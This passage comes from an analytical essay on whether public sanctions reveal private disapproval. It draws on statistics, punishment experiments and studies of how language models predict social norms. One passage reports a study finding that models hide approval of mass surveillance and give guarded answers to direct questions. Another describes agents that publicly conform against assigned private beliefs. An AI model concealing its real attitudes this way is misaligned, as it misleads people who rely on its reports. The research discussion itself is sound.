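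This is good evidence against a large effect. If fear of onlookers had been suppressing, say, a fifth of the likes for controversial accounts, the change should have been easy to see. A small effect is harder to rule out. Chuai and colleagues treat any effect within 1% of zero as negligible and conclude that the true effect is null, but the interval for their overall estimate is wider than that range.

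They also asked 203 American users how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public or private. On risky topics such as abortion and immigration, privacy raised the average answer by 3 to 5 points out of 100, or about 8% to 14% above the starting levels. But nearly half the participants first heard of X's change from the survey, and Chuai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people act on only about half of their intentions. Allowing for both, one might expect likes to rise by roughly 2% to 4%. The comparison with safe accounts can't rule out a rise of that size. The comparison with reposts gives an interval whose upper end is a rise of only 0.5%, but it assumes that likes and reposts would otherwise have moved together, and in two of the weeks before the change they had already diverged by more than 4%.

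Authors could still see who liked their posts, so the likes were never fully private, but for most of these accounts that probably doesn't explain the missing rise. The political influencers' posts averaged about 6,000 likes each, so an author was unlikely to notice any one like or hold it against the person who gave it. X did hide likes from the friends, relatives and employers a user might worry about. In a small community, though, the author may be a colleague or a neighbour, so the author's ability to see likes could matter a good deal.

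It would matter even more for criticism, because the person most likely to resent a rebuke is its target. Hiding the critic from everyone else would remove only part of the risk. X has no public dislike button, and the study can't show whether people would condemn more or less if nobody could see them do it. It also doesn't test whether people who feel outnumbered would post more, since someone who likes a politician's post may be surrounded by thousands of others who agree.

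The totals also don't show who gave the likes. Suppose a small group of heavy users gave 90% of them and never cared who was watching. If everyone else then liked 20% more posts than before, the total would rise by only 2%.

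## What can a learner infer from sanctions alone?

A learner that knew how common self-censorship and false enforcement were could correct for both, but a record of sanctions doesn't contain that information.

Let *r* be the share of a community who privately disapprove of a behaviour. Let *s*₁ be the probability that one of these people sanctions it on seeing it, and *s*₀ the probability that anyone else does. The share of onlookers who sanction is then

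*p* = *r* *s*₁ + (1 − *r*) *s*₀.

Self-censorship lowers *s*₁ and false enforcement raises *s*₀. The learner observes *p* and must infer *r* from one equation with three unknowns.

Take two more invented offices, Ashby and Brook. In Ashby, 80% of employees privately disapprove of leaving at five. They criticise 60% of the early departures they see, and their colleagues criticise 10%. In Brook only 20% disapprove, and they criticise 90% of the departures they see. The other 80% don't mind, but they are anxious to look committed and criticise 40%. Of every 100 people who see someone leave:

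| | Ashby | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Disapprove and criticise | 48 | 18 |
| Don't mind but criticise | 2 | 32 |
| Disapprove but say nothing | 32 | 2 |
| Don't mind and say nothing | 18 | 48 |

Half the onlookers criticise in both offices, so *p* is 0.5. A learner that mistook *p* for *r* would underestimate *r* by 30 points in Ashby and overestimate it by 30 points in Brook. Nearly all the critics in Ashby mean what they say, while almost two-thirds of those in Brook don't. Silence is also hard to interpret, because most of the silent people in Ashby disapprove and hardly any in Brook do.

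The learner can still predict how people will react. It could accurately warn a newcomer to either office that half the onlookers will object, just as the classifiers in the berry game correctly predicted punishment in groups that had settled on blue.

### Why more data don't help

If half of 100 onlookers criticise, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 40% to 60%. With 10,000 onlookers it narrows to between 49% and 51%, but *r* could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The same record would be expected if nobody disapproves and *s*₀ is 0.5, or if everybody disapproves and *s*₁ is 0.5. We can't rule out any value of *r* even if we assume that people who disapprove are more likely to sanction. Statisticians call this an identification problem because different states of the world produce the same data, and we can't distinguish them by collecting more of it.

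Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In their case, *r* is the share of people infected, *s*₁ is the chance that an infected person tests positive, and *s*₀ is the chance that a healthy person does. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (2021) describes a statistical learner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on results like these. Even infinite data would only narrow its beliefs to a set of explanations that fit the data equally well, and how likely it considers each one relative to the others would depend on its prior. A learner that initially considered every combination of the three rates equally likely would therefore estimate *r* at 50% in both Ashby and Brook, however long it watched.

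Outside knowledge about the two rates does help. Rearranging the formula gives

*r* = (*p* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀),

so a learner that knew Ashby's rates could calculate 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Partial knowledge gives bounds, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows for diseases. Suppose the learner knows only that *s*₀ is at most 0.1. The smallest possible *r* then occurs when everyone who disapproves speaks up (*s*₁ = 1) and false enforcement is as common as it can be (*s*₀ = 0.1). That gives 0.4 / 0.9, so at least 44% of the community must disapprove, which rules out Brook. To find an upper limit, the learner also needs a minimum for *s*₁. If *s*₁ is at least 0.6, for example, *r* can't exceed 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%.

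A learner can tighten the bounds if it has information about how the two rates are related. In both Ashby and Brook, private disapproval raises the chance of criticising by 50 percentage points. Given this difference and an upper limit of 0.1 on *s*₀, a learner could raise its lower bound from 44% to 80%.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) points out that some uncertainty about prevalence always remains while the test's error rates are uncertain, and that the false positive rate matters most. In the original office of 100, twelve people criticise an early departure at some point in the month, so *p* is 0.12 if we count people instead of occasions. With the true rates of criticism, 27% among those who disapprove and 6% among the rest, the formula correctly estimates that 30% disapprove. If the learner assumed that nobody criticises insincerely,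 it would estimate 45%. If it assumed that 10% of those who don't mind still criticise, it would estimate 12%. When sanctions are rare, a few insincere critics account for much of the total, so a small error in *s*₀ causes a large error in *r*.

### Watching the same people more than once

A learner often knows who made each comment, so it can see how the same person reacts on different occasions. A result in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies here. If a population consists of two hidden groups, three yes-or-no observations per person are almost always enough to recover the size of each group and its response rates. The proof assumes that within each group, a person's behaviour on one occasion gives no clue to their behaviour on another.

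Two observations are not enough, and Ashby and Brook happen to show this. The share of people who criticise on both of two occasions is 29% in each office, and so is the share who criticise on neither. The offices differ only when the learner sees each person on three occasions:

| Criticises on | No occasion | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 19.7% | 27.9% | 35.1% | 17.3% |
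| Brook | 17.3% | 35.1% | 27.9% | 19.7% |

With data on a few hundred employees, a learner could tell these patterns apart. In Ashby, it would find that 80% of people criticise often and 20% rarely do.

The mathematics doesn't show which group privately disapproves. A learner would naturally assume it is the group that criticises more, which is probably right in most communities. But after the cascade in the Emperor's Dilemma, everyone was enforcing the norm except the few agents who believed in it, so a learner making this assumption would pick the wrong group.

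The two groups may also have nothing to do with attitudes. They could be talkative and reserved people, or people hoping for promotion and people about to retire. Independence is doubtful too, because some people are louder than others who hold the same view, and colleagues copy one another. The theorem also takes the number of groups as given. Repeated observation adds information, but the learner can't use it to estimate *r* without making assumptions about people that it can't check against the record.

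### Does it help to model people's motives?

A learner might instead try to infer *s*₁ and *s*₀ from people's reasons for sanctioning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that their framework could be extended to distinguish agents who are motivated to punish from agents who punish strategically, to signal support for a norm.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the general difficulty with this approach. It divides whatever produces a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which includes all the reasoning, biases and mistakes that turn those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This remains true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do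 in every situation.

Suppose an employee criticises every early departure. She may be acting sensibly on a wish for people to stay. She would behave the same way if she wanted nothing and criticised by reflex, or if she wanted people to leave and always did the opposite of what would help. We would dismiss the last two explanations as silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. Some of the silly explanations are among the simplest available, and the one that reverses her wishes is about as simple as the sensible one. (This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the computer language used to measure it.) They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's wants or reasoning, which it can't deduce from observation alone.

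People share many such assumptions and a designer could build them in, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But common sense helps less with false enforcement than with the silly explanations. A colleague might criticise someone because she minds the behaviour or because she's afraid of looking slack. Both explanations are ordinary, and both are consistent with the assumption that people are roughly rational.

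A wrong assumption about motives can also lead to large errors in what a learner infers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises theoretical work showing that a learner with an incorrect model of behaviour almost always infers incorrect rewards. When actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred rewards.

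Sometimes even a correct account of motives isn't enough. *Moral Inversion* (2026) models a publicly known payoff for endorsing something, such as looking virtuous. The payoff changes what endorsements reveal to later observers, although people's private information stays the same. In an extreme case, the boss offers a bonus for criticising early leavers that is large enough to make everyone do it. Then *s*₁ and *s*₀ are both 1, and *p* is 1 whatever people privately think, so even a learner that knew fully about the bonus would learn nothing about *r*.

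### How people interpret a punishment

People face a similar problem when they see someone punished, and they use prior beliefs to solve it. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) told 358 American adults about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". The authority could punish the act harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority, both before and after learning each of the authority's responses.

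Each participant read six scenarios with different background information. In one, the authority cared about justice, and participants weren't told how wrong the act was. They rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it didn't. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference was only about 0.7 points. When participants already knew that the act was wrong, they drew conclusions about the authority instead, rating it 2.2 points more motivated by justice if it punished the act than if it didn't. When they knew that the act was harmless, punishing it made the authority seem about 1.5 points less motivated by justice.

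Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a model in which observers imagine the authority choosing a response *x* to maximise

*U*(*x*) = α_T *T*(*x*) + α_J *J*(*x*) + α_S *S*(*x*),

leaving out two scaling constants. *T* is the harm to the target, expressed as a negative number, and *S* is any direct cost or benefit to the authority. *J* is highest when the punishment is in proportion to the wrongness of the act. The three weights represent the authority's motives: how it feels about the target, how much it cares about justice and how selfish it is. After seeing the response, the observer revises beliefs about all three weights and about the act's wrongness together. When Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to five of their six scenarios and used it to predict the sixth, its predictions of how beliefs about wrongness would change had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real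 changes. Simpler models that predicted each belief directly from the features of the punishment did worse.

A norm learner built this way would have a clear advantage over one that takes every sanction at face value. In a second experiment, participants learned more about an act's wrongness when an ally of the target punished it or a competitor let it pass, although the evidence was weaker in one of the two conditions. In an office, a system could similarly give more weight to criticism from someone who had reason to keep quiet. It could also decline to draw a conclusion. In an earlier, 100-person experiment, Radkani and Saxe (2023) found that participants were much more likely to answer "I don't know" about an act's wrongness if the authority was not motivated by justice.

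But joint inference doesn't remove the identification problem. Radkani and colleagues showed participants the same authority harshly punishing daxing four times. One group started out believing that daxing was wrong, and another that it was harmless. After the four punishments, the groups were still 2 points apart on its wrongness, and they now also differed by about 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice. The model predicts this split even though it assumes everyone updates their beliefs rationally. When the second group instead started with no view of daxing but trusted the authority, the two groups came to agree. People's conclusions from the same evidence depended on their starting beliefs, as would those of two learners with different priors about Ashby.

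False enforcement also doesn't fit neatly into this model, which assumes that the authority responds to how wrong the act is and that the observer tries to infer this from the response. The model doesn't separately represent a punisher who privately thinks the act is fine but believes that everyone else minds. Such a person's gain in reputation could count as a benefit to the punisher, though the experiments didn't test that. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) comes closer by modeling punishers who consider how observers will judge their motives. To apply this model to a community, a learner would need to know how much each person cares about being judged, and whose judgement they have in mind.

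### Learners that allow for conformity

*Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) uses a simulation to show what can go wrong when a learner has to guess at such beliefs. Its 50 agents belong to five equal groups that like to drink different amounts. Each agent has an impression of how common each preference is. At each of 5,000 steps, every agent chooses how much to drink, and another agent sees the choice. Conformity, *c*, is the probability that the choice reflects the drinker's impression of what others like rather than the drinker's own desire, and it is set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

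The agents don't sanction one another. They infer what others want from how much those others drink, and then update their impression of the population. They still face a problem similar to a norm learner's, because the drinking they see reflects both private preferences and social pressure.

"Simple" learners assume that people drink as much as they want to, while "complex" learners assume that others conform as much as they do themselves. At conformity levels of 0.5 and 0.8, the complex learners were less accurate than the simple learners at working out which group a drinker belonged to. They did no worse only at 0.2. Chen and colleagues had expected the complex learners to be more accurate, since the agents really do conform.

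Complex learners know that others conform, but not what norm those others think they are conforming to. Each learner therefore assumes that others share its own impression of the norm. It also uses that impression as its starting estimate of what any given drinker wants.

To see how this goes wrong, reduce the five groups to two, light drinkers and heavy drinkers, and set *c* to 0.8. Suppose a complex learner thinks that 70% of people want to drink heavily, and then sees someone drink lightly. It reasons about an imagined 100 people who all share its view of the norm:

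- Of the 70 who want to drink heavily, 80% are conforming at any moment, and 30% of those drink lightly because that is how common light drinking seems to be. That makes about 17 people.
- Of the 30 who want to drink lightly, 20% follow their own wishes and 80% conform, with 30% of the conformists drinking lightly. That makes about 13 people.

The learner therefore infers that the light drinker probably wants to drink heavily, and raises its estimate of the share of people who want to do so above 70%. This makes it even more likely to interpret the next light drinker as a conformist. A simple learner that assumed people drink as much as they want to would have been right more often.

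In the full simulation, complex learners with conformity of 0.5 or 0.8 each came to believe that almost everyone belonged to a single group. They disagreed about which group, because small differences in what each saw early on grew into certainty. Simple learners misjudged more individuals as conformity rose, but still correctly believed that the population was diverse.

This comparison somewhat favors the simple learners. The five groups were equal in size and every agent started out believing this, so the simple learners only had to keep a belief that was already true. We can't tell from these runs how well they would have discovered that, say, 80% of people wanted to drink lightly. The agents' desires also never changed, and every agent could meet every other.

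The simulation shows only that allowing for conformity can backfire when a learner assumes that everyone else shares its estimate of the norm. An AI system could make the same error by substituting its own estimate of the public norm for members' beliefs about it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner comes close to this when it assumes that everyone already knows the rules. Data on perceived norms would remove the need to guess. In the original office, for example, a learner could use employees' average estimate that 65 of their colleagues disapprove, but it would still need to know how strongly that belief influences what they say.

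### What would identify private disapproval?

Sometimes a learner only needs to know whether private disapproval is rising or falling. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ stay the same and *s*₁ is larger, *r* moves in the same direction as *p*, and at least as far. For example, if the share of onlookers who criticise falls from 50% to 40%, private disapproval has fallen by at least 10 percentage points. But *s*₁ and *s*₀ may well change too, as they did in the Emperor's Dilemma when converts to the norm stopped enforcing it.

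A channel in which people gain nothing by pretending would provide a lower bound on *p*. If *s*₀ is zero there, everyone who criticises means it, so *p* is at least *r*. Suppose anonymous comments removed all the false enforcement in Ashby and Brook without affecting the sincere critics. Then 48% of onlookers in Ashby and 18% in Brook would criticise, and the learner could conclude that at least 48% in Ashby disapproved. It still couldn't tell how many people in either office disapproved in silence. A secret ballot in which everyone votes honestly would count them too, because *s*₁ is then also 1 and *p* equals *r*.

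A learner could also be trained on cases where people's private attitudes are known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and the network learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour without any theory of how people act. They prove that, with enough data, its predictions become as good as predictions from behaviour can be. For a norm learner, the examples would pair people's sanctions with their private attitudes, perhaps taken from a confidential survey. The survey would also provide estimates of *s*₁ and *s*₀.

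The guarantee holds only if the people in the training data behave like the people the system will later observe. If a learner learned Ashby's rates from such examples and applied them to Brook, where half the onlookers criticise, it would infer that 80% of Brook disapproved, when the true figure is 20%.

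## Do current language models learn the public norm or the private one?

A language model can answer questions about whether it's acceptable to leave an office at five without having seen any comments from that office. Its developers have already trained it on a large amount of text, and usually on people's ratings of its answers. Examples that pair what people say with what they privately think would teach a model to tell the two apart, but neither kind of data provides them systematically. Studies so far suggest that models have learned public norms well but tend to overestimate how strictly people enforce them. It is much less clear how well models can estimate what a community privately thinks.

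### What text and ratings record

People write most text with readers in mind. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes the text behind language models as full of human "inconsistencies, norms, and strategic expression". A rebuke may end up in a forum thread or a novel, but someone who sees a colleague leave early and thinks nothing of it has nothing to write down. In the invented office, the 36 critical comments and 4 defences could end up in a training set, but the opinions of the 84 people who said nothing could not.

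Private views also appear in text, through anonymous confessions, published results of confidential surveys, and novels whose characters hate the rules they follow. A model's training data may therefore contain both the public norm and private dissent from it, though the norm probably appears far more often.

A model may also learn more from people's reactions than how to imitate them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that this training shifted small models towards the underlying beliefs. The shift was about as large when the researchers excluded the test situations most similar to the training ones. If some reactions in ordinary text are feigned, a model might likewise acquire a belief that the people reacting never held. This is a guess based on the finding, and the experiment did not show it.

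Human ratings can reflect either norm, depending on the question raters answer. Suppose the 100 employees rate whether leaving at five is "appropriate". If they give their own views, 30 will say no. Many more will say no if they answer for the office, because on average they think 65 colleagues disapprove. Some surveys deliberately ask about other people's views. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) used an established method in which participants report how society views various groups, rather than their own views. A model trained on ratings like these would learn the perceived norm even if every rater were honest.

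### Closer to the average than any participant

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's ratings came that close to the average. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points, and each did better than at least 98% of participants.

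The comparison favours the models because only they were predicting the average. A participant who says there is nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema counts as making an error if other people mind.

Whether GPT-4.5 was predicting private attitudes or a perceived norm depends on what the participants were reporting. Strimling and colleagues treat a rating of appropriateness less as a personal preference than as an estimate of a shared norm, and they use this view to justify comparing the model's task with the participants'. If they are right, GPT-4.5 is excellent at predicting a perceived norm, and the study didn't measure private attitudes separately. The results would instead mean that GPT-4.5 is excellent at predicting private attitudes if the participants were giving their own opinions.

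Even with a separate measure of private attitudes, an average over 555 scenarios could hide the ones where public and private views differ. The two probably agree about most of these behaviours, since few people privately approve of, for example, fighting in church. Suppose they differ by 3 points in 20 scenarios and not at all in the rest. Learning only the public norm would then add at most about 0.1 points to a model's average error in predicting private attitudes, which would be hard to notice in a total of 0.68.

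In six of its ten largest errors, GPT-4.5 rated the behaviour as more acceptable than participants did, so its worst mistakes were not mainly too strict. One of the six was running at a football game. It rated the other four behaviours as less acceptable than participants did. For example, it gave reading in church 2.7, while participants gave it 6.4, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymn books and Bibles. The four models tended to err in the same direction as one another, so averaging their answers would leave much of the error in place.

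### Perceived support and actual support

In the global climate survey, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income, but the average guess was 43%. When Powdthavee and Geiger had four models predict that guess country by country, they varied what the models knew. In one condition the models received only the country's name. In another they also received the survey's figures on how many people there would give. The table shows their average errors in percentage points:

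| | Country name only | With actual support added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Providing the actual level of support improved Claude's and Llama's estimates of how much support people perceive among others. It made GPT's and Gemini's estimates worse, because they stayed too close to the figure provided. Given all the available facts about each country, GPT and Gemini put the average gap between actual and perceived support at 15 and 14 points, when the real gap was 29.

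Claude did much better, but a low error here doesn't require any grasp of how people misjudge one another. An ordinary regression on the same country statistics, fitted to 80% of the countries and tested on the rest, did about as well as Claude, with an error of 4.8 points against 4.6. (Claude had the harder job in one respect, since it saw no worked examples.)

These results can't show whether a model represents the two quantities separately, because the researchers never asked the models to estimate actual support. A model that had learned only the public impression could produce every figure in the first column. One could test this by giving each model only a country's name and asking it to estimate both actual and perceived support. Average answers around 43% for both would suggest that it had learned only the impression, while averages near 69% for actual support and 43% for perceived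 support would suggest that it had learned both. Three of these models have training data from after the survey's publication, so one would also have to rule out memorization of the results.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, did ask two questions. Their 200 participants came from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They read about situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference, such as wanting to start eating before the host does. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Six models, most of them small, answered the same questions. The table shows how often each group chose the preference over the custom:

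| | What I would do | What is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, range across countries | 23% to 42% | 19% to 41% |
| Models, average | 33% | 15% |

The average difference between participants' two answers across the five countries was under 2 points, though Brazilians allowed the preference for themselves 12 points more often than they thought others would approve of it, and South Africans 7 points less often. For the models, the average difference was 17 points. The models clearly distinguish the two questions but exaggerate the difference, mainly because the norm they describe is too strict. When asked what is appropriate, five of the six models allowed the preference less often than participants from any of the five countries did.

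That is useful evidence against the idea that models simply merge personal choices with norms. It is weaker evidence about private attitudes, because people may follow a custom they dislike to be polite. Borah and colleagues suggest a similar reason why some participants chose the custom for themselves more often than they thought others required it. Participants also judged customs in countries other than their own, so they were not always members of the community in question. Some of the models were also erratic. In a separate check, OLMo's answer was to follow the custom 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second.

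### Expecting too much punishment

Text leaves out most of the occasions when nobody reacted to a broken norm, so models that learn about reactions mostly from text might overestimate how often people react. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found an error of this kind. They collected 450 short descriptions of people breaking norms, called NormReact, and asked 871 Americans how observers would and should respond. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, staying away and offering praise. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected responses from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and coworkers, and 60% from strangers.

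Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more negative sanctions than the participants did. They were least accurate about strangers, whom people mostly expect to do nothing. The open-weight models greatly overestimated gossip. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while the participants still preferred restraint.

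GPT-5.2 and Gemini judged how wrong the acts were much as participants did, so their error seems to be about how people act on their disapproval. In the office, 22 of the 30 people who disapprove of leaving early never say so. A model that expected them to speak up would warn a newcomer of more criticism than he would face. It might also take their silence to mean that they don't mind.

The human answers in this study are participants' expectations of how observers would react, not records of how observers did react. Rai and colleagues point out that people may themselves overestimate how harshly others react, in which case the models overestimate it even more. The models could also be more accurate than the participants, and only a record of real reactions would settle that. Rai and colleagues suggest that the models predict harsher reactions than people do because training text contains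 too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint, later training rewards decisive answers, and safety policies encourage open condemnation. They tested only models that had gone through the later training, so they can't say which stage is responsible.

Stronger models may also be better at picking up a public norm during a conversation. *SCENE* (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats whose scripted members enforced a norm, such as a formal or informal way of addressing one another. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm less often after their first violation if they had seen more examples of it beforehand. The other four models, all open-weight, showed no measurable effect. Across the models, direct rebukes led to a correction 80% of the time, compared with 61% for mockery. This skill would help a system fit in at a workplace, but it would not reveal whether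 most people there would privately be happy to drop the norm.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) assigned private beliefs to language-model agents and had them discuss policies in groups. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The instructions gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. Across eight models, between 64% (GPT-4o mini) and 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents conformed in public. YS concludes that pluralistic ignorance emerges in all eight.

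The experiment shows that an agent can be given one opinion and express another, an ability that is also useful for acting and writing fiction. Because the private beliefs came from the prompt, the experiment can't show whether a model can work out what a real community thinks.

The instructions also encouraged conformity by telling opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and describing signs that most other people supported the policy. When YS removed both elements, conformity fell in seven of the eight models and rose in one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It then ranged from 52% to 92% across the models, which is good evidence that the explicit push doesn't explain all of the conformity. But the agents were still under some pressure, because the scenarios described who was backing the policy and YS had asked for scenarios in which dissent would have negative social consequences.

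The way YS counted conformity is harder to defend. A program scored each statement by looking for words such as "oppose", "concerns" or "makes sense", and counted neutral statements as conforming. An opponent of the policy who asked how small landscaping firms would pay for new equipment might use none of the listed words and so be counted as conforming. In a human group, we might call that self-censorship or even cautious dissent, but not preference falsification.

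YS checked the program against human judgements for GPT-4o mini. The human raters found more conformity than the program did, 70% against 58%, so the keywords don't seem to have inflated the total for that model. But the raters, like the program, sorted agents only into those who conformed and those who dissented, so their figure doesn't separate conforming agents who praised the policy from those who merely avoided the issue.

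After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents from three of the models what share of the group opposed the policy. This bears more directly on norm learning, because the agents were estimating private attitudes after seeing a public discussion. The true figure was 80%, but GPT-4o mini's agents guessed 66% on average, GPT-4o's 49% and Kimi-K2.7's 42%. All three models erred towards the public norm, though the instructions had already suggested that others were supportive, which could account for some of the error.

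The guesses also raise a doubt about the label. Only 15% of GPT-4o mini's agents thought that opponents were a minority, yet nearly two-thirds of them conformed. Most of them underestimated the opposition but knew which side was larger, so their conduct resembles preference falsification at least as much as pluralistic ignorance. GPT-4o fits the label better, since 58% of its agents put the opposition below half. (The equivalent figure for Kimi-K2.7 is 0.1%, which is impossible if its average guess was 42%, so one of those two numbers must be wrong.)

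### How to test it directly

No published study appears to have asked a model both what members of a real community privately think and what they believe about one another, then checked the answers against measurements the model couldn't have seen. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. The study had four models play students in the Princeton drinking study and rate themselves, their friends and the average student. Even without a description of the student they were playing, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.98 out of 1 for reproducing the differences between these ratings.

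Those scores are less impressive than they look. The scoring divides the error in a model's estimate of the gap by 10, so a model that reported no gap when the real gap was 2 points would still score 0.8 on that component. The Princeton study is also one of the best known in the field, so the models may well have learned its results from their training text.

A better test would use a community that has only just answered a survey, such as a company, a college or an online forum. In a secret ballot, 400 members would say whether they disapprove of each of 50 behaviours. They would also guess how many others do. Meanwhile the researchers would collect the community's visible praise and criticism. With 400 voters, the margin of error on each result is about 5 points, which is small next to a gap like the office's 35. Each model would then estimate both the ballot result and the average guess.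 In the office, the answers might look like this:

| What the model has learned | Private disapproval | Members' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Both quantities | 30% | 65% |
| Only the perceived norm | 65% | 65% |
| To take comments at face value | 90% | 90% |
| That private disapproval is always half of what people suppose | 33% | 65% |

The model in the last row would do almost perfectly on leaving at five but badly on stealing colleagues' lunches, which nearly everyone condemns both publicly and privately. The 50 behaviours should therefore include some with no gap and some that members privately mind more than others suppose. Otherwise a model could do well just by assuming that people are secretly lenient. Borah and colleagues found exaggerated differences, which suggests that this is a real risk.

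With enough variety, the researchers could fit a regression that predicts a model's estimates of private disapproval from the ballot results and the members' guesses. A weight near 1 on the ballot and near 0 on the guesses would mean the model was tracking private attitudes. The reverse would mean it was giving the perceived norm as its estimate of private disapproval.

Researchers should ask each model the questions twice, first with only a description of the community and then with its record of comments added. The first round would test what the model had learned in training. The second would test whether it adjusts for silence and insincerity or treats the comments as an accurate record of what members think. Comments alone can't identify private disapproval, so any success would have to come from the model's general knowledge of how people behave. The members' own guesses provide a natural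 benchmark, because a model that came closer to the ballot results than the average member would have information about the community that most members lack.

It would be a mistake to have a model play 400 members and count their votes. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026) compared simulated publics with real survey respondents in Chile and other countries. In its main comparisons, the simulated people's preferences had between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance of real people's. A simulated office might be nearly unanimous where the real one splits 30 to 70. Asking the model for a percentage instead avoids this problem.

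Questions also need careful wording, because models may give guarded answers on sensitive subjects. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a technique from survey research in which respondents say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The results indicated hidden approval of mass surveillance in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Asking a model directly what a community secretly tolerates might likewise produce the most respectable-sounding answer, so researchers should ask for the same estimate in several ways.

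The test should cover the leading models of late 2026, since the studies above used older ones. It should also compare models before and after training to follow instructions. Borah and colleagues found that this training made Llama more likely to let a personal preference override a custom and Mistral less likely. If this training also changes how well a model estimates private disapproval, developers could correct the problem at that stage without replacing the text the model first learned from.

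## How can private disagreement be measured and used to correct a norm learner?

The simplest way to find out what people privately think of a norm is to ask them anonymously. Designers of a norm learner could ask employees whether leaving at five is wrong, then compare the answers with the comments in the record. This works if people answer honestly. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions that must all hold for respondents to have a reason to answer dishonestly. They must have someone in mind, such as a boss, a neighbour or even themselves. They must also believe that this person could learn their answer, prefers a particular answer, and could punish them for giving a different one.

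An employee who gets a form from the personnel department may think all four conditions hold, even if the form promises confidentiality. An outside pollster who collects no names might convince her that her boss will never find out what she said. If she still doesn't trust the pollster, researchers can use questions that hide her answer even from the person asking.

### Hiding an answer in a list

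In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which. The other group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I see nothing wrong with leaving at five". If the first group's average count is 2.10 and the second's is 2.45, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.35, so about 35% of people hold the sensitive view.

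The harmless statements hide individual answers by adding noise, which also makes the estimate imprecise. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points, so the 95% interval for the true share runs from 23% to 47%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of 3 points. In the invented office of 100, with 50 people per group, the list's margin would be 39 points, which is too wide to be useful.

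Blair and colleagues estimate that a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, it gives a better estimate than the direct question only if pressure distorts the direct answers by more than 5.5 percentage points. Researchers can roughly halve the variance by giving each respondent two different lists and adding the sensitive statement to one of them.

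To estimate how much pressure distorts answers, Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases. The results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points. People appeared to overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average, but the differences were close to zero for several kinds of prejudice. For many everyday norms, then, an ordinary anonymous question will probably be more accurate than a list experiment.

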